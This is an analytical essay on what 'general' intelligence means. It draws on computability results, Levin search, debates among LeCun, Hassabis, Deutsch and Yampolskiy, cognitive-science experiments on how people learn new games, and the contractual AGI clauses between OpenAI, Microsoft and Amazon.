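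Yampolskiy quotes a 2017 paper in which Max Tegmark and colleagues argued that neural networks succeed partly because physics tends to produce simple patterns, such as symmetry and effects that act mainly over short distances. In an X-ray, for instance, neighbouring pixels usually show the same bone. Yampolskiy also quotes Chollet, who distinguishes "any task at all", which the theorems cover, from any task that could arise in our universe.

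Under this reply, general tools can still work, but only if they have priors suited to their world. The priors can be very broad, such as a preference for simple rules or an expectation that objects persist, but a tool needs some priors however well it builds models.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many learning methods leave room for priors by taking two inputs, the data and a set of candidate hypotheses. Theorists can then prove that a method does well compared with the best candidate in the set, without assuming anything about the world as a whole. The method is general, but someone or something has to supply a suitable set for each problem. Engineers who supply the set provide part of the generality, while a machine that supplies its own has a way of choosing it that acts as a prior.

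### Why Solomonoff induction can't be computed

Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Its prior is one of the broadest anyone has proposed, because it assumes only that the data come from a process a computer could simulate. A machine that could run it would be close to a general tool for prediction.

No machine can find the exact weight of every prediction, because of the halting problem. It would have to determine which programs would reproduce the data so far. Some programs will have printed nothing after a billion years, and no general method can tell whether they are about to print the right answer or will run forever. A computer can improve its estimates of the weights by running more programs for longer, but it can't always determine how far the estimates still are from the true values.

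Every predictor that a computer can run fails completely on some computable problem, whether or not it is based on Solomonoff's method. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of ones and zeros, we can write a second program that runs the predictor on the string so far and prints the opposite digit. The predictor will be wrong every time, even though a computer program produced the string. Solomonoff induction would eventually learn to predict the string, since the second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, but no computer can run Solomonoff induction.

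Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, this argument assumes nothing about which problems are likely. But it produces a string designed to defeat one particular predictor, and a different predictor could learn it easily. A poker opponent with a copy of the player's program might simulate it to choose moves that defeat it, but the weather doesn't depend on a simulation of the forecaster.

### Levin search

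In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search over all programs that a computer really can run. It works on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number. The search runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. It stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. The total time is at most about

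$$T = 2^{\ell} \times t$$

- T is the time the search takes.
- ℓ is the length in bits of a program that solves the problem.
- t is the time that program needs to run and have its answer checked.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the program with the best combination of length and speed sets the limit on search time. The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If some 40-bit program can factor numbers quickly, the search takes at most about 2⁴⁰ times as long as that program, whether the number has ten digits or ten thousand. In this sense, Levin search is as fast as the best possible method, apart from a constant factor.

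The constant matters a great deal in practice. If the program that solves a problem takes a millionth of a second, the limit on the search time is:

| Length of the program | Search time |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years |
| 100 bits | 40 million billion years |

For the 1,000-bit card-game program in the earlier example, the factor is about 10³⁰¹.

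Prior knowledge reduces the constant. If the search uses a programming language with the right parts built in, a program that would have taken 60 bits might take only 20, and the search would finish in a second instead of 36,500 years. A language model can help even more, because it doesn't try programs in order of length. If it writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, a thousand attempts will probably be enough, however long the program is. The systems that wrote software for unfamiliar games could succeed where a blind search would have been hopeless, mainly because their training had already made useful programs far more likely than useless ones.

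### *The Relativity of AGI*

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how likely each task is, a measure of success, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. To qualify, a system must meet nine requirements, including succeeding on most tasks, adapting to each with limited practice, doing better on new tasks after experience with others, and judging its own chances of success accurately.

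Under the definition, a system that does well on some tasks and badly on others fails to qualify if the tasks it does badly are common enough. Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can disqualify it, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If a system is allowed to fail 5 per cent of tasks, replacing 6 per cent of them with a task it always fails would disqualify it, but replacing 1 per cent might not.

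The paper's main result is that no program can correctly decide, for every AI system, whether it is AGI in this sense. Majumdar derives this from Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to almost any question about what programs do. A program might run an arbitrary calculation before doing anything useful, so deciding whether it will ever behave well can require deciding whether that calculation ends.

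This reasoning doesn't easily apply to systems with a limited budget. If a system has to finish each task within an hour, an examiner can run it for an hour and see what it does. If a computer can also calculate how likely each task is, an examiner with enough time could estimate the system's success rate to any precision needed, and so decide whether it passes unless its rate is exactly at the pass mark. The paper doesn't explain why Rice's theorem would still apply here.

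Even if the theorem did apply, it would rule out only a test that is always right about every possible system. People could still test a particular system, and AGI might still be possible to build. Majumdar concludes that schemes in which an AI improves itself by certifying each new version as AGI are ill-posed. But a developer, or an AI, could use ordinary tests that are right most of the time, as engineers do with other software.

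The paper is more useful on how people talk about AGI. Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive a category error unless they specify the tasks and how to measure success. A forecast of when AI will be able to do 90 per cent of the jobs that existed in 2025 largely avoids this criticism.

### Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI

The results so far limit what a machine can do across all possible problems. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machines can't even match people on the problems people face. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, claimed that machines could not master human dialogue except in very restricted settings, and that AGI would require it. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, give a broader argument:

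1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system, so AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, based on seven features that Simon (2024) sets out in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. For example, a complex system's parts and boundaries change over time, energy from outside keeps it from settling down, and tiny differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. A brain has all seven features. Landgrebe and Smith believe that their argument covers every possible kind of AI software, and that machines will never have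 even the general abilities of a crow. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

Rapaport (2024) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith show at most a practical limit. Turing proved that a program solving the halting problem would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They find all the known ways of modelling complex systems inadequate, and cite eminent physicists who doubted that anyone would ever find a better one. Rapaport points out that physicists before Newton could have made a similar case against the discoveries that calculus later made possible.

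Rapaport also argues that a perfect model may be unnecessary. A driverless car that caused some serious accidents would still be worth having if it caused fewer than human drivers do. People manage with incomplete models of the world, and a complete one might contain too much detail to be useful. An AGI also doesn't have to copy a brain, since it only needs to perform within the range of human ability.

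The point about perfection is slightly unfair to Landgrebe and Smith, who, according to Simon, count a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for its job. But that standard makes their conclusion harder to establish, because they have to show that no approximation will ever be good enough for human-level work. Approximations are sometimes excellent. Simon notes that the equations for several bodies moving under gravity usually have no exact solution, yet NASA hit an asteroid 160 metres wide from 7 million miles away and changed its course. Approximation works less well for the weather, which NASA can't predict a month ahead.

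Simon also questions the idea that people can cope with a complex world but computers can't. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, humans don't cope either. If it means something easier, Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that a computer couldn't do it.

### How the argument has fared

Landgrebe and Smith thought neural networks couldn't master conversation because nobody could collect a representative sample of conversations to train them on. The first edition of their book came out in the same week as ChatGPT. Chatbots now talk about almost any subject, and GPT-4.5 usually passed for human in the Turing test described earlier. The 2019 claim that machines couldn't cope with dialogue outside narrow settings now looks wrong, whether or not chatbots understand what they say. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes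 continuing disagreement about whether language models have passed the Turing test and whether passing it shows intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith also stressed that the Go program AlphaGo couldn't discover the rules of other activities. GPT-6 Astra discovered the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games by playing them. Games and mathematical proofs are weaker tests of their main argument, because both have fixed rules, and the two expected machines to do well in such settings.

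Paid work is a better test. Machines still do worse than people at open-ended work, but their scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen faster than one would expect if a mathematical barrier limited them.

These results weaken the second step of the argument the most. None of these systems emulates a human brain, and their engineers had no equations for predicting what a particular person would say next. They trained networks on a vast amount of text and tested whether the results were good enough. The second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. To defend it now, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify something people can do that this approach will never do well enough. The fact that complex systems resist exact modelling isn't enough to identify such an ability.

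### What "any problem" can still mean

No machine can build an adequate model for every possible problem, or even for every problem that some program could solve. But none of the arguments rules out a machine that could do so for every problem people can solve. People solve these problems with limited time and evidence, so suitable priors evidently exist, at least in brains. Researchers would have to test a machine to find out whether its priors are as good.

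The weakest useful reading of "building a model for any problem" is that a system must build an adequate model for most problems in a stated range, within stated limits on time and data. The requirement covers most problems rather than all because any fixed program will have blind spots. The range must be stated because success depends on how well the system's priors fit the problems it meets.

Stating the range in advance also makes it possible for the system to fail. If a mail-sorting machine's stated range includes new postal districts, an examiner can give it a redrawn map and check whether it still sorts letters correctly.

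## Whether the human mind is general

Most definitions of AGI refer to people, and the most workable reading of "any problem" is any problem that people can solve. Researchers disagree about how wide that range is. If people are specialists who notice only the problems that suit them, a machine could match them at everything and still be fairly narrow.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the phrase means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only looks general to us. His example was chess, where computers easily beat people because playing well requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people don't have enough memory for that. Yet robots still can't do what any cat can do. This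 is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and calculus, which people find hard, have tended to be easier to program into computers than seeing and moving, which people find easy.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system can, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines". He also drew a different lesson from chess. Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster, doesn't play perfectly, but Hassabis finds it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

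In their paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues reply that they aren't confusing the two terms, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't consider obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

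Part of the dispute is about words. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually in every domain where people are intelligent. A reply under the LessWrong post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* points out that most people would call such a machine an AGI. Someone who shared all of LeCun's expectations could call it "human-level AI" instead. But LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about what a human mind can learn.

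### LeCun's counting argument

About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun asks us to imagine that each fibre is either on or off, so that the brain receives a million bits. A rule for recognising something, such as a face, has to answer yes or no for every possible pattern of bits. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, so the number of possible rules is

$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

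A brain could apply only a tiny fraction of these rules. Even if it could store 10¹⁵ bits, which is a generous estimate, it would have at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ possible states, and so could apply at most that many rules. The number of possible rules is 2 to the power of about 10^301,030.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to any physical machine. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a computer that stored one bit on each of them would still miss almost all the rules. If this makes people specialised, nothing could be general. The argument also can't explain why a person is more general than Deep Blue. Nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of answers, like most of the problems in the no-free-lunch theorems, so people lose very little by being unable to learn them.

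Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes a better example from LeCun, a thought experiment in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, but neighbouring points in a scene no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because connections in the visual cortex are mostly local. If he is right, the visual cortex has a strong prior that neighbouring signals belong together, so it isn't an all-purpose learner.

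Chess is weaker evidence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. But generality is about the breadth of what people can learn, not how well they play chess. A person who loses every game to a computer can still learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and draughts the next day.

### Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines

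A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could carry out the steps of any computer program. In that sense people are universal, but so is a laptop with unlimited storage, even one used only for chess. Carrying out a program is also different from learning. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man follows every rule correctly without learning any Chinese.

Hassabis's claim was about learning, and it is false if we take "anything computable" literally. Every predictor that a computer can run fails completely on some computable sequence. If brains work like computers, each brain also fails completely on some sequence, and adding memory would only change which one. Hassabis may have meant only that people can learn a very wide range of things. That could well be true, but it doesn't follow from the theory of Turing machines.

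Time is the more practical limit. Someone who carried out one step of a program every second, without sleeping, for 120 years would complete about 3.8 billion steps. An ordinary laptop does that many in a few seconds. A learning method that takes a computer an hour is therefore useless to a person working by hand, even though they could carry it out in principle.

The invention of chess is also weaker evidence of generality than it seems, because people design games that people can play. Quantum physics is better evidence, since nobody designed atoms to suit the human mind, but we can list only the parts of physics that people have understood.

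### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hassabis. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a species either can create new explanations or can't, and any species that can is universal in this sense. He compares this to number systems, where a small change can let a limited system express any number. Human brains are slow and forgetful, but computers can make up for both. On this view, an AI might think faster than a person, but a person with enough time and memory could understand anything the AI could.

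This suggests an answer to the scrambled optic nerve problem. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. A scientist with recordings from the fibres could use this to work out which ones carried signals from neighbouring points, then design a second device to put them back in order. So people could solve the problem by understanding it, even though the visual cortex couldn't.

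Deutsch's claim is hard to test, because someone who fails to understand a theory might still succeed with more time. Computers can check proofs line by line in Lean, and a person could confirm each line without understanding why the theorem is true. If understanding such a proof took a thousand years, Deutsch would count it as within human reach, but no one would live long enough to understand it.

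Yampolskiy reaches the opposite conclusion by using a stricter definition. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. One counterexample is enough to disqualify people, and he gives several, all from the narrow AI programs of 2020 or earlier:

- estimating what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice;
- recovering a password from the sound of typing;
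- telling a person's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the back of the eye.

Yampolskiy also notes that people can't learn some of the things animals do. His conclusion that the human mind isn't general follows from his definition, but probably nothing else meets that definition either. For any predictor, there is a sequence it always gets wrong that another predictor may find easy, so no program can learn everything that other programs can. Yampolskiy equates AGI with superintelligence, and his concept is closer to what Chollet calls universality, which extends beyond the tasks that matter to people.

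His examples also apply only to what he calls "computer-unaided humans". People couldn't see the signs of smoking in the photographs, so they built a computer model to detect them. Under the model-building claim, this counts in favour of human generality.

### How people reason about unfamiliar situations

These arguments are about what people could learn in principle. Psychologists can also study what people do when they meet something new, and one hypothesis closely resembles the model-building claim. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people construct a small mental model for each situation and reason within it. They express this as two approximations:

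$$P(A \mid M) \approx P(A \mid \tau, K') \approx P(A \mid \tau, K)$$

- A is the answer to a question, and P is its probability.
- τ (tau) is the problem, including the facts the person has been given.
- K is everything the person knows.
- K′ is the small part of that knowledge that seems relevant.
- M is the temporary model built from it.

Someone guessing who will win a canoe race might use what they know about the paddlers' strength and effort but ignore what they know about tax. If they hear that one paddler has hurt a shoulder, they can add injuries to their model.

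Wong and colleagues tested the idea with short stories about sports tournaments. Participants read who had beaten whom, then answered eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and the results of future matches. They gave five guesses for each question to show how uncertain they were.

| Experiment | What participants read | Number of participants |
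|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full explanation of what affects results in tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon | 78 |
| 2 | The same stories, with the main factors named but not explained | 80 |
| 3 | Stories about tug-of-war or canoe racing, with new details from other people | 20, plus 20 who wrote the details |

The details in the third experiment included an energy drink and a pulled muscle. The researchers hadn't chosen them, so no model designed in advance could have covered them all.

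The researchers also built a computer version of the hypothesis. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read each story, listed relevant background knowledge and wrote a short program describing how the factors affected the results. In one program, an energy drink multiplied a competitor's pulling strength by 1.3. The researchers then used a standard statistical method to calculate the answers from the program.

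In all three experiments, the system's answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. The system also matched people better than the same language model did without a program, except on the biathlon, where the two did about equally well. The gap was largest in the third experiment. The language model alone tended to give surprising results too much weight. After a fast competitor lost once, it could rate a slower one as equal or better, whereas people gave more weight to the earlier results.

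This is good evidence that people combine new facts in a coherent way, as a model would allow. It is weaker evidence that they do so with anything like a program, because different processes can produce similar answers. The system was also worse than people at inventing new concepts. For example, it couldn't properly represent an injury that affected only later matches until the researchers gave it an example of events in order. The comparison used a language model from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better on their own.

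### How people learn new games

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues studied learning by trial and error. They recruited 300 people to play 90 simple video games, with 20 people for each game. Every object was a plain coloured block, so a key didn't look like a key. The researchers told players which buttons they could press and to try to work out the rules.

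People usually learned a game within a few minutes, or several hundred moves. Tsividis and colleagues compared them with two kinds of program. DDQN, a neural network from the 2010s, starts by trying moves at random and gradually learns which ones lead to rewards. EMPA, which the researchers designed, looks for a theory of the game. It deliberately brings together objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, chooses the rules that best explain what happens, and simulates possible moves before making them. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

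$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{moves taken}}$$

A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 moves scores 0.005. One who completes two levels in 100,000 moves scores 0.000008, or 625 times less.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of them. In one game, players push boxes into holes to reach a key. People and EMPA typically finished all five levels in under 1,000 moves, while DDQN needed 250,000 for the first two and never solved the rest. People and EMPA also touched deadly objects only a few times, while DDQN touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

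EMPA explored the games much as people did, which supports the idea that people form theories of new games and use them to plan. But it had a large advantage because it expressed its theories in the language the researchers used to write the games. This language could describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games with ten kinds of object, but it already included ideas such as pushing, picking up and chasing. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. A later system, in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), reuses concepts from earlier games and adapts them to new ones by writing programs.

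DDQN's slow learning shows how much a learner gains from starting with suitable concepts. Tsividis and colleagues attribute people's concepts to evolution, development and culture, and leave open how much each contributes. DDQN's results don't show that machines in general learn slowly, since GPT-6 Astra has matched or beaten the typical successful human player at unfamiliar games.

### Built-in abilities

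Some of these concepts appear very early. Infants already divide the world into objects and agents with goals, and young children expect objects of the same kind to behave alike. EMPA's designers copied these assumptions because they make learning faster, although they slow it down when they are wrong, for instance if two identical blocks behave differently.

Brain damage also suggests that the mind has specialised parts. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise most other objects. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are naturally ready for some kinds of thinking and not others, rather than having a single all-purpose way of processing information. For example, people easily learn to speak but find abstract logic hard.

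Yampolskiy quotes an example from Chollet. People are good at drawing a short route through all the points scattered on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of going to the farthest remaining point each time. A program that compares whole routes can switch to the second task simply by keeping the longer of two routes instead of the shorter. An all-purpose reasoner shouldn't find the second task so much harder. People seem to rely on a way of seeing short routes that has no equivalent for long ones.

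Chollet also notes that people can't picture objects in four dimensions. But mathematicians prove theorems about four-dimensional shapes using equations, so people can sometimes understand things they can't picture.

LeCun is therefore right that much of the human mind is specialised, but this doesn't conflict with the experiments on new situations and new games. People could use the same specialised abilities in many temporary models, much as a programmer uses the same library of functions in many programs. These abilities would make some models easy to build and others hard. Nobody has measured how far people can go beyond their specialised abilities.

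### What the g factor shows

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, *g*, that affects performance on every test. Many later studies have found the same pattern, and it is the main reason that a single IQ score can predict how well people do at school.

The correlations between test scores don't prove that the brain contains a general problem-solver, or that some people have a better one. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, unrelated abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose the mind has 100 independent abilities, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. In a set of ten such tests, a single general factor would account for about 55 per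 cent of the variation in scores, although no ability is used in every test. Good health or schooling could also produce the correlations by improving many abilities at once.

The *g* factor also describes differences between people, not the range of things people can do. If nobody can solve a problem, everyone gets the same score on it, so the score can't correlate with anything. Chollet points out, in another passage Yampolskiy quotes, that test designers include only tasks people can perform, so problems like this don't appear in intelligence tests anyway. Abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognising a chair from any angle, hardly affect *g* either. People who run fast may also tend to jump far, but this doesn't tell us that the human body can do everything a body could do, such as fly.

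A machine's IQ score is even harder to interpret. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the link between solving IQ-test puzzles and having other abilities is a fact about humans, and that a language model's above-average IQ score doesn't show that it can respond flexibly to a wide range of real situations.

### People with tools, schooling and colleagues

Hassabis and Yampolskiy reach opposite conclusions about whether the human mind is general, partly because they are talking about different things. Hassabis praises the human brain for inventing the 747, but that took many thousands of people, who had computers, wind tunnels and centuries of earlier science. Yampolskiy says that people can't multiply 317 by 913, by which he means people without a pencil.

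| Task | Untrained adult without tools | Trained adult with tools | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a card game from a friend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | Almost never | Yes | Yes |
| Interpret a chest X-ray | No | Yes | Yes |
| Design an airliner | No | No | Yes |

Majumdar argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. Even the most capable person needs a suitable environment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space.

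The tools a test allows can make people look more or less able than they are. A person who doesn't know how to play chess can beat Carlsen by using a chess program, but the win is due to the program. Taking away everyone's pencils would be just as misleading, because writing things down is one of the main ways people build models too large to hold in their heads. Chollet's measure can separate the two cases by counting the chess program as prior knowledge, since it already contains a solution to the problem. Blank paper contains no solution, so using it well is part of the person's ability.

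The same rule could apply to machines. A harness that preserves an AI's notes is like paper, while one with a ready-made strategy for the task is more like a chess program. An examiner comparing a person with an AI could then give the person a laptop if the AI can write and run code, or neither paper nor a laptop if the AI has to answer directly.

The best comparison depends on its purpose. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can replace an accountant should compare it with an accountant who has software and colleagues. A psychologist who wants to know how a mind works without help should remove the tools. To test the model-building claim, the best human comparison is probably one adult with ordinary tools and time to learn. An untrained person without tools is too easy a standard, because people normally use tools and instruction to solve new problems. No individual has ever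 matched a whole society, so that standard is too hard.

Yampolskiy suggests that an AI combining all the separate abilities of the machines of 2020 would on average outperform any individual person across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. An AI can also be more like an organisation than a person, because a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. To compare an AI fairly with one adult, an examiner would have to limit the number of copies, the computing power and the tools.

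### Strange intelligence

After choosing a person and a set of tools, we still have to decide what it means for a machine to be at the same level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there may be no such level. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. To score a system with one number, someone has to divide the tasks into types and decide how much each type matters. Two equally reasonable methods might give the same system very different scores.

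Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who rejects the usual picture of AI progressing from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. Schneider thinks AI could become far better than people at some things while remaining worse at others, without ever passing through a stage where its abilities resembled a person's. They call this pattern "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of systems that think like us. Familiarity comes in degrees, with a dog being more familiar than an octopus, which is more familiar than an AI.

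A single bizarre mistake is therefore weak evidence of a system's general ability or lack of it. Researchers can change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference but an image-recognition program mislabels it. Some critics conclude that the program never understood what it was looking at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people also make ridiculous mistakes with optical illusions, and that nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one brilliant result doesn't show that a system has broad ability.

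Recent AI systems fit this description well. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 on the ARC-AGI-3 games but worse on Epoch AI's office tasks. Which of the two ranks as more intelligent depends on how much weight one gives to games and office work.

Some comparisons are still possible despite this argument. Bennett's rule ranks one system above another if the first can do every task the second can and more, so it needs no weights. Weights also needn't be arbitrary if they are chosen for a purpose. For example, an employer can weight tasks by the hours staff spend on them to find out whether a machine matches the average employee overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

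"Human-level" can therefore describe a level of performance on a particular job or test, but probably not a level of intelligence as a whole. Computers passed the human level at arithmetic long ago and at chess in the 1990s, and reached it on unfamiliar grid games in 2026. They still fall short on most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

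## Who declares that AGI has arrived, and what depends on it

Anyone who announces that AGI has arrived has to choose a standard, and no institution has the authority to choose one for everybody. For several years, the choice could also have cost companies a lot of money, because OpenAI's contract with its main investor, Microsoft, gave Microsoft certain rights only until AGI arrived.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

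When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which described AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI had declared that a model met this definition and Microsoft had disagreed, the outcome could have depended on whether "most work" meant most jobs or most wages.

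In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had a more concrete test for AGI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and be able to generate returns of about $100 billion for early investors, the most those investors were entitled to. OpenAI was then losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

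The profit condition protected investors, who couldn't lose their rights until OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay them in full. The condition has little to do with intelligence, since a popular narrow product could earn just as much. Fletcher and Khan (2026) add in *Pathways to AGI* that it is unclear what would count as an AI "generating" a profit. They also think a threshold like this can reward companies for delaying a declaration or staying vague about what their systems can do.

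Other industries write contracts about uncertain events more carefully, but they can rely on measurements or regulators that have no equivalent for AGI. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose payments depend on whether a disaster happens and which have moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. When one drug company buys another, some of the price may depend on whether the US regulator approves a drug by a certain date.

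The vague wording also let outsiders dispute whether AGI had already arrived. Fletcher and Khan describe a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, claimed that GPT-4 and two related models were already a form of AGI. If a court had agreed while Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, Microsoft might have lost its rights to products it was already selling.

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what test they would use. Several things depended on their decision:

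- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models to software developers, would be exclusive only until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products now lasted through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, so it had less to lose from a declaration than before.

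In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the companies had changed the terms again. Its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the rate as 20 per cent of revenue. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. If he is right, the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI builds AGI.

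Another contract may still depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI. The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* repeats a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once, and $35 billion more if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock-market listing. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report. According to GeekWire, Amazon's filings name two events that would force it to buy the remaining shares. One is a listing, but the definition of the other is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether it involves AGI.

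### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported dozens of test scores, but the main text didn't call it AGI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but didn't tie this to one model, and thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) attributes a stronger remark to Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

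Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Huang runs Nvidia, which made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts this as Huang's third such declaration. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but his September post didn't mention that test. Nobody had yet shown that Astra could pass it.

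Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly had one, since Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, mostly because of demand for AI. That incentive doesn't make his claim false, but nobody could check the claim without a definition.

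People at OpenAI differed in tone. On the day of Huang's post, its chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Astra's nearly perfect results on unfamiliar games are some of the best evidence for its generality, but ARC Prize, which produced that evidence, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Earlier in the year, when people could solve the games and AI mostly couldn't, ARC Prize had written: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." These positions are consistent, because failing the games can be evidence against AGI even if solving them doesn't prove it. Similarly, a driving examiner can fail someone who can't park, but being able to park isn't enough to pass. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the games, before it saw Astra's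 result, that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

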